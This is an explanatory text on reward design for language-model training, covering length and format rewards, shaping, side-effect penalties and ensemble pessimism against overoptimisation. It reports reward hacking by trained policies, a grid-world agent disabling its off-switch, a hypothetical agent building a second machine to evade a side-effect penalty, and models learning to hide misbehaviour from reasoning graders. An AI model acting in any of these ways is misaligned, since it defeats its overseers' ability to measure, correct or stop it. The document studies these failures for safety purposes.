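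### The weight as an exchange rate

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They get more problems right when they write more, up to a point, but every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the designer subtracts a fixed penalty for every 1,000 tokens. The table shows the average score for one imaginary model.

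| Problems | Tokens | Accuracy | Score at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Score at 0.10 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 70% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Easy | 6,000 | 72% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 6,000 | 45% | 0.33 | −0.15 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise accuracy by at least 2 points. On easy problems, going from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens raises accuracy by only half a point per 1,000, so the best length is 2,000. On hard problems, the same increase raises accuracy by more than 6 points per 1,000, so the same penalty makes 6,000 the best length without the designer having to identify which problems are hard.

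At 0.10, the best length for easy problems falls to 500 tokens, and long answers to hard problems score below zero. An empty answer scores zero, so the policy gains nothing by attempting the hard problems at any of these lengths.

A designer who knows the costs can calculate the penalty's weight. If 1,000 tokens cost one cent and a right answer is worth 50 cents, the penalty per 1,000 tokens should be 0.02 of the reward for a right answer. Without such figures, the designer has to set the weight by guessing what a right answer is worth.

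*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the general condition, which is that the best length L satisfies

dAcc(L)/dL = λ

where Acc(L) is the accuracy at that length and λ is the charge per token. Any positive charge therefore stops the policy before its accuracy peaks. The paper proposes rewarding length early in training and charging for it only once accuracy has levelled off. But the same condition applies to whatever charge is in force at the end, so a schedule can't remove the trade-off. Any gain over a fixed charge of the same final size must come from the path that training takes, as with resets of the reference model.

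If the length penalty applies only to right answers, and right and wrong answers are equally long, the average score becomes Acc(L) × (1 − λL). At a penalty of 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, hard problems then score 0.05, 0.16 and 0.18 at the three lengths. The best length is again 6,000 tokens, because most long attempts at hard problems fail and failures are no longer penalized. The drawback is that the penalty does not discourage long wrong answers.

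### Length bias in reward models

Before reasoning models became common, trainers worried about length mostly because reward models tended to give longer answers higher scores. Raters often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A policy can then raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text adds nothing useful.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward on three preference datasets. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded length alone, training still produced most of the usual improvement over the starting model. They also tried several ways to stop answers from getting longer, including length penalties, but none worked equally well in every setting.

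Language models that act as judges can also favor longer answers, which makes improvements hard to interpret. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, on a benchmark where a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. They then used a statistical model to estimate the win rate if both sides' answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

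A length penalty can offset the bias towards long answers on average, but it also penalises useful detail. Trainers can instead remove the bias from the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, chosen so that the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. This removes much of the pattern that would teach the reward model to associate length with quality. The model could still learn to favour long answers on some kinds of question and short ones on others, if these differences cancelled out across the dataset.

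### How length penalties for reasoning models fail

DeepSeek used no length penalty when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of its R1 model, to solve problems with checkable answers. The model's answers grew steadily longer, while its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But DeepSeek found that the finished R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions. Many researchers have since tried to shorten this reasoning without losing accuracy.

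*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a length reward and compares it with two earlier ones. The table gives average accuracy and answer length over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 | 15.9% | 697 |
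| Correctness plus cosine length reward | 33.7% | 463 | 9.5% | 9 |
| Correctness plus Kimi 1.5 length reward | 35.9% | 424 | 13.3% | 98 |
| Wang and colleagues' conciseness reward | 42.5% | 597 | 16.4% | 425 |

With the cosine reward, which varies with length along a cosine curve, the Llama model stopped reasoning and wrote answers of about nine tokens. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 28.8% to 10.0%. On the multiple-choice science benchmark, it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing among four options. Wang and colleagues call such cases length collapse and treat them as reward hacking. Giving a bare answer may instead have been the best policy under the weights they chose, in which case the fault was in how the reward weighted length against accuracy.

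The length reward from Kimi 1.5, a model by the company Moonshot AI, has no fixed exchange rate. It compares each answer with the others in a group of attempts at the same problem. A right answer of length L gets a bonus of

0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A wrong answer gets the same amount if it is negative and nothing otherwise. Among right answers, the shortest therefore earns 1 point more than the longest, before weighting, whatever the gap between them. If the gap is 5,000 tokens, the charge is 0.2 per 1,000. If it is 10 tokens, the charge is 100 per 1,000. The pressure to shorten doesn't ease as the answers get shorter, and only an opposing loss of accuracy can stop it.

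The training algorithm can also cancel the weight the designer chose for a length penalty. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards differ only in their length term, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that term's weight. A penalty of 0.001 then affects the policy about as strongly as a penalty of 0.1. This happens most often on hard problems, so the policy learns to shorten its answers where it most needs longer ones.

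Wang and colleagues' own reward avoids this by multiplying instead of adding:

reward = correct × [1 + αc(s + d)]

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, c is a conciseness score from a small trained model, and α is a weight. The factor s shrinks during training, and d is larger for problems the policy usually solves. Wrong answers all get zero, so a group with only wrong answers has no effect. Replacing the multiplication with a weighted sum lowered the score on validation problems by 9.8%.

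The results are better evidence that this reward shortens answers safely than that it improves accuracy. The Qwen model's average score was 3.2 points higher than with training on correctness alone, but 2.5 of those points came from five extra right answers on a benchmark of 40 questions. Accuracy fell slightly on the two largest mathematics benchmarks. A KL penalty might also have prevented some of the collapses under the other rewards, but the researchers trained without one.

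Other designs relax the penalty where it is likely to do harm. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers fall below a length that depends on the model, and uses a penalty that is milder on long answers. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty's weight during training according to the model's accuracy.

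*DLER* (2025) takes the opposite approach, setting a fixed limit beyond which an answer earns no reward. It reports reasoning up to 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and attributes this to the training recipe used with the limit. If so, some of the losses that researchers attribute to length penalties may come from the training algorithm. Someone still has to choose the limit. In the imaginary example, a limit of 2,000 tokens would barely reduce accuracy on easy problems but would reduce it from 45% to 20% on hard ones.

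### Rewards for format and language

A format reward depends on how an answer is laid out. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between designated tags, which made the reasoning easy to separate from the answer. It gave this reward the same weight as the reward for correctness. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same total reward as a correct answer without them.

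Giving format and correctness equal weight does little harm when the format is easy to learn and doesn't interfere with solving the problem. Once every attempt has the tags, they all get the same format reward, so it stops affecting training. The equal weight matters more while the policy is still learning, or if the format competes with correctness. For example, Ackermann and colleagues found that training without a KL penalty favoured formatting over right answers. A designer can avoid this trade-off by rewarding a right answer only if its format is also right.

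The language a model reasons in is harder to regulate. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward, writing a tenth of the words in another language lowers it by 0.1, so doing so increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

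Experiments with other models suggest why keeping to one language can reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that making QwQ-32B-Preview write only Chinese in response to Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points but raised it on a set of questions from Chinese college entrance examinations. The tests blocked the other language as the model wrote, so they may overstate the loss of accuracy for a model that learned to work in one language during training.

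*Think Natively* (2025) tested removing the language reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose, so a designer who measured only accuracy would have counted the change as an improvement, but the model then answered every question in English, whatever language the user had written in.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompting models to reason in the user's language lowers accuracy most for languages with little training data, although it can help on questions about local culture. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), R1 still mixed languages despite its consistency reward, and restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters improved performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the purpose is to let an auditor read the reasoning,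 the designer could require reasoning in a language that both the auditor and the model handle well, and require the user's language only for the answer.

Penalising the content of a model's reasoning carries a different risk, because the model may learn to stop writing about misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

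### A reward that spread goblins

Rewarding one kind of behaviour can also encourage habits that the reward's designers never considered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. As with the GPT-4o sycophancy, no evaluation had flagged the habit. OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar.

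The goblin mentions came from a reward for playful language in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words. In its account, OpenAI doesn't specify whether a fixed rule or a trained model calculated the reward. In either case, the reward was meant to encourage a style but also favoured particular words.

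OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without those instructions. Developers also reuse model outputs as examples for later training, so a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. Its evidence that the habit spread this way is persuasive but indirect, because it doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward.

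OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its programming tool. A trainer could easily compare outputs with and without a suspicious word before using a reward, but would have to suspect the word first, and few people would have thought to test for "goblin".

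### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Length, format and style rewards all change which policy is best. When the main reward comes only at the end of a task, a trainer may add earlier rewards just to make the task easier to learn, but poorly chosen ones can change the task too. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal, with a bonus for riding towards it and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the bonus on part of every lap.

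Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints safely. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the terms cancel along any route except at its ends, so they add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero wherever a task can end, every policy gets the same total, −Φ(start), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

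For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding five metres closer then earns 5 points and riding five metres back loses them, so a lap earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an added term depends only on the state, the action and the next state but can't be written in this form, it makes a wrong policy the best one in some task. The term may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

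For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text written so far. A penalty of α per token matches shaping with Φ equal to −α times the current length, except at the end of the answer. Φ has to be zero there, so shaping would add the whole penalty back. A length penalty is never added back, so it changes the best policy.

*Length Value Model* (2026) applies this distinction to a network that predicts, at each token, the total penalty for the tokens still to come. Trainers can use the prediction to optimise length directly, which changes the objective, or as a potential, which changes only how learning proceeds. When it is used as a potential, a step that brings the end of the answer closer than expected earns an immediate reward. The expected remaining penalty is zero when the answer ends, so the sum of these rewards depends only on the prompt. Every answer to a given prompt therefore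 has the same amount added to its reward, which leaves the best policy's probabilities unchanged, even with a KL penalty.

The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policy. A good potential can speed up learning considerably, but a poor one can misdirect the policy for a long time before training corrects it.

### Penalising side effects

Designers can penalise length because they expect it to be a problem, but they can't list everything that might go wrong when a robot carries a box across a room. If the reward covers only the delivery, the robot loses no reward for breaking a vase on the way. Some researchers have therefore tried to penalise side effects in general, by measuring how an action changes what the agent could do afterwards.

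Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one such measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. They subtract β times the following quantity from the reward:

d = (1/N) Σₓ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, and N is the number of possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, and ranges from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. The penalty grows when the agent makes states harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.

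Suppose the room contains ten vases, and ignore travel time, so that reachability is either 0 or 1. Each vase is intact in half of all possible states, so breaking one makes half of them unreachable, and d is 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. A simpler penalty for making the starting state unreachable would add nothing after the first vase. Relative reachability penalizes every broken vase, but each adds half as much as the one before.

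Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured abilities instead of states in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They gave the agent several auxiliary goals and penalised actions that changed how well it could pursue them:

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing would let the agent earn 10 on one goal and 6 on another, a total of 16, while an action changes these to 7 and 8. The changes of 3 and 2 add up to 5, so the penalty is 5/16 of λ. In small grid worlds, randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid damage, such as pushing a box into a corner from which it couldn't be moved.

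The absolute value matters because it also penalizes gains in ability. In one of the grid worlds, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it. Disabling the switch takes away none of the agent's options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. An agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whereas the agent with the full penalty left it alone.

Both methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices causes a different problem.

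| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent prevents changes that it didn't cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the effects of its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent did nothing at this step | The agent has no reason to repair earlier damage |

Krakovna and colleagues showed the first two problems in grid worlds with a conveyor belt. When the belt carried sushi to a customer, an agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been irreversible. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of the belt. An agent with the inaction baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never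 acted. Stepwise inaction avoided both problems. But under this baseline, an agent that opens a door and lets in the rain has no reason to close the door, because by the next step the door is already open in the comparison state.

Inaction isn't always a safe baseline for measuring side effects. A driver who does nothing on a motorway soon crashes, so a penalty measured against inaction discourages steering. Designers would need a different baseline, such as following the lane, but choosing one requires some of the task knowledge that a general penalty was meant to replace.

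Here too, the weight λ sets the exchange rate between task reward and the penalty for side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high value, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lowering it until the agent does useful work. This is safer than starting low, but it assumes that useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal reduced side effects, and the agent still completed its tasks.

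An agent can also satisfy these formulas without avoiding the harm. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how an agent might build a second machine to pursue its reward. The penalty measures only what the first agent can do. If the first agent keeps its abilities close to the baseline, for instance by restricting its movements, the second machine can change the world a great deal with little effect on the first agent's score.

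## Penalising outputs whose reward is uncertain

A penalty on length or side effects applies even to outputs that the reward model scores correctly. Trainers can instead penalise outputs whose scores they have little reason to trust. Where feedback is sparse, they assume that the reward is lower than estimated, an approach called pessimism.

The main argument for pessimism is that a policy trained towards high scores tends to favour overrated outputs, even when the reward model is right on average. If sixteen answers are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average.

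### Subtracting disagreement

When reward models that are equally accurate on familiar outputs disagree about a new one, the feedback probably says little about it. Trainers can therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score each output by

mean − k × standard deviation

This is a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of the reward, and k sets how low. The table shows this bound for three answers scored by three reward models.

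| Answer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 4.5, 1.0, 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

B has the higher mean reward, but A has the higher penalised reward once k exceeds about 0.6. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy outputs B 2.7 times as often as A when it is optimised for the mean reward, and about half as often as A when it is optimised for the penalised reward with k = 1.

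C's true reward is 1, but all three models add about 3 points for its confident tone. The penalty subtracts just 0.1, so C outscores both other answers at any k. Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share.

The rule also requires scores with a common zero point, which reward models trained on comparisons don't share by default.

### Experiments with ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a large reward model to supply both the training labels and the "true" reward; theirs had 7 billion parameters. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, then trained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each on the same data, varying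 only the random seed.

The researchers compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. (Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so λ, unlike k, depends on the scale of the rewards.) They first sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles raised the final true reward over the average for single reward models by up to about 75% with noisy labels and up to about 30% with clean labels. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty.

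Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or applying the variance penalty reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the true reward considerably. Ensembles therefore let the policy move further from the reference model before overoptimisation began.

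This was a favourable test, because the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. The label errors were also random flips, unlike errors that come from habits human raters share. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models built from one language model with ensembles built from five separately pretrained ones. Both did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs, so their agreement was weaker evidence of quality.

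The models disagreed more as the policy trained, particularly under a weak KL penalty, so their disagreement was a useful sign that the policy had moved beyond familiar outputs. But some reward hacks received high rewards from every model in the ensemble, as answer C does. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factuality and too long when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

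Separate pretraining also takes a lot of computation. Even ensembles that share a pretrained model need extra memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that trainers could add to any single reward model.

### Deriving the size of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from one formula. They treat the reward of each output as a probability distribution p and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times KL(Q‖p) for the change. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which leaves an effective reward of

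−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β falls to zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. For a Gaussian distribution it is exactly

mean − variance/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The paper uses the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, so there is no extra weight to tune. Relaxing the KL penalty therefore strengthens the penalty on uncertainty. The researchers chose this for simplicity and note that the two values could differ.

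The table applies both formulas to answers A and B.

| β | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.44 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.55 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.11 | −13.25 |

With the full formula, A and B are almost tied at β = 1, and A scores higher when β is smaller. At β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives B a lower score than any of the three models did. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is too pessimistic but still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 models.

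The same paper shows that pessimism doesn't follow from reading the KL penalty as Bayesian inference. There, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and averaging it over an uncertain reward gives an effective reward of β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is higher than the mean reward. At β = 1, B would get an effective reward of 3.74. A trainer who subtracts a penalty for uncertainty is therefore also assuming that reward errors will tend to hurt, which is reasonable when the policy selects for those errors.

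The derived weight is reliable only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. A rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same label, and training on these labels tends to make reward models badly calibrated. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording raters' confidence but report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether 1/(2β) works better than a weight found by trial and error.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

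Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it cannot penalise outputs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead build pessimism into the DPO loss. They assume the reference model generated both answers in every pair, so the data contain little evidence about answers the reference model rarely gives.

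An answer with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 will appear about twice in 1,000 pairs, so a single careless label can make it look excellent. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the best policy can make an answer up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as before. This answer could then make up most of the policy's output. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight limits the factor to 1 + 1/0.1, or 11, so the answer's probability can't exceed 1.1%.

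Huang and colleagues argue that chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's answers carries over to another policy's answers. Their coverage coefficient takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages this ratio over the new policy's answers. The coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and a high value means that the policy favours answers with few comparisons.

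Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If ρ is an answer's probability relative to the reference model, DPO uses β log ρ as the answer's implicit reward, and χPO uses

β(ρ + log ρ)

Suppose the data support a 90% preference for one answer over another, β is 0.5, and the rejected answer's probability stays unchanged. To express that preference, DPO has to make the preferred answer 81 times as likely, whereas χPO has to make it only about 4 times as likely. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to zero, where the formula linking rewards to the policy breaks down.

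Under the paper's assumptions, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any chosen policy shrinks at least as fast as √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve this bound. Ordinary DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy it could have learned. In one problem Huang and colleagues constructed, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n at any β, because a small β lets it overfit and a large one keeps it too close to the reference policy.

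The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a single score for each answer explains them. The paper proves that no comparable guarantee is possible for preferences in general.
- The model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, and its implicit rewards stay within a known range.
- The trainer chooses β to suit the coverage coefficient of the policy they hope to match. A choice made without that knowledge gives a weaker guarantee, and the researchers say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

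This bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, like the bound for several reference models, so it also gives little information about datasets of realistic size. It also concerns the score that explains the raters' choices, and that score includes any bias the raters share.

The researchers' preliminary experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

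| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO both did best with one pass at β = 0.05, the usual setting for DPO, and the difference between them at that setting is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that its performance drops less at poor settings. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, since the same β restrains the policy more in χPO than in DPO.

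### Training against the worst plausible reward

A trainer who knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour can rule out many possible true rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that remains. This is called max-min optimisation because the policy maximises a reward that an imaginary adversary minimises.

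The adversary's choice has an exact solution. After standardising, any reward with correlation r to the proxy is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with it. If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the first part contributes rg. The uncorrelated part is worst when it penalises exactly those changes in behaviour that the proxy gain doesn't account for. The guaranteed gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then

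rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee subtracts a penalty based on χ² alone, so it can be needlessly low. In the earlier three-answer example, where one answer was a reward hack, their formula guaranteed a change in true reward no worse than −0.61 at β = 1. The max-min formula gives −0.51, which is the actual change.

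In this example, the adversary can choose between only two sets of rewards. One is the true set, 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The other is 1.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 6.3 for C, which has the same mean, spread and correlation with the proxy. The max-min policy has to do well under both, so it answers B 89% of the time and C 11%. Its mean true reward is 1.77, compared with 1.72 under Laidlaw and colleagues' rule. It still sometimes answers C, the hack, because C could be excellent given the known correlation.

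Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The table compares it with the earlier chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions, or on answers for the language model. The scores come from the new paper's runs. The worst-case columns give the lowest reward consistent with the assumed correlation, in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean.

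| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

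Max-min training improved the worst-case score, which it optimises, in every environment. It earned less true reward than the chi-squared penalty in three environments and more in two. This comparison is biased towards the chi-squared penalty, because the researchers chose that penalty's weight using the true reward but chose r for max-min training using the worst-case score. A reward-model ensemble, tested only on the language model, scored 16.12, barely above the reference.

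By definition, the reference policy scores zero under every reward the adversary may choose, so a perfect max-min policy would never have a worst-case score below zero. All five policies did, so either training missed the optimum of its objective or the estimates behind the scores were inaccurate. Both the objective and the scores depend on a network that estimates how often each policy visits each state, and Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that the network may miss rare states. The worst-case scores also leave out states that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the reward could be.

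Results varied with the assumed correlation, r. In the tomato world, true reward was 8.24 at r = 0.4 but only 0.13 at r = 0.1 and 0.16 at r = 0.7. In all four environments with a full search over r, assuming 0.1 gave less true reward than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute such results to excessive caution, but caution alone would have kept the policy near the reference, with a matching score. They recommend starting with a moderate r or estimating it from gold labels. With 200 labels and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. A cautious trainer would use the lower end, though the interval can't account for a hack too rare to appear among the 200 labels.

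A trainer who knows more about the true reward can restrict the adversary further, and another version of the method does this by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This version earned more true reward than ordinary max-min training in both environments where the researchers tried it, scoring −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic simulator. The adversary's weights also show which features make the policy most vulnerable. But when the researchers let the adversary use the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training, the worst-case result in the pandemic simulator fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

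### What pessimism costs

Pessimism suppresses good outputs along with bad ones when both are unfamiliar. If answer B is really worth 4, a trainer who sets k to 1 gets A instead and loses 2 points of true reward. An original proof and persuasive nonsense may both make the reward models disagree, and the penalty then lowers both scores. Taking the lowest score, the most cautious rule, can therefore do worse than milder rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

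The trainer also has to choose k, which multiplies the models' disagreement and so sets how cautious the penalty is. Coste and colleagues, who could measure the true reward, found that λ = 0.5 worked best, though many other values did well. A trainer who cannot measure it has to compare values of k using gold labels, as with any other penalty weight. A value that suits one ensemble may not suit another, because models that share their pretraining disagree less even when they are just as wrong.

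Collecting more feedback can also reduce the uncertainty itself. Huang and colleagues note that gathering new preferences on the policy's own outputs during training reduces overoptimisation, although it is often too expensive. A cheaper option is to check only the outputs on which the reward models disagree. Hahami and colleagues cite a method that sends these outputs to a stronger language model to judge. A single gold label for B would show whether its high scores were accurate. But this procedure would never select C, because all three models agree on it.

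## What happens when the prior is wrong

Priors and penalties protect against faulty feedback by giving more weight to an assumption, which helps only if the assumption is at least roughly right. More feedback slowly corrects some wrong assumptions but never corrects others, and in a few cases it makes the result worse.

| Error | Effect of more feedback | What can reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
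| The prior is too confident | The estimate improves, but far too slowly | Feedback well outside the range the prior predicts | A wider prior |
| The prior excludes the truth | The estimate settles on the nearest permitted answer | Patterns in the errors that noise wouldn't produce | Testing the assumption before imposing it |
| The prior is wrong about something the feedback never measures | None | Independent reference cases | Collecting such cases, or adding another kind of measurement |
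| The assumed noise is wrong | The estimate can get worse | Single models predict much worse than their average | Giving the evidence less weight |
| The assumed link between people's choices and their goals is wrong | The system learns the wrong goal more precisely | Choices on questions with known answers | Stating the assumption and testing it where possible |
| Errors in the reward can be enormous | Little, because the errors are rare | Extreme scores on unusual outputs | A limit on the reward |
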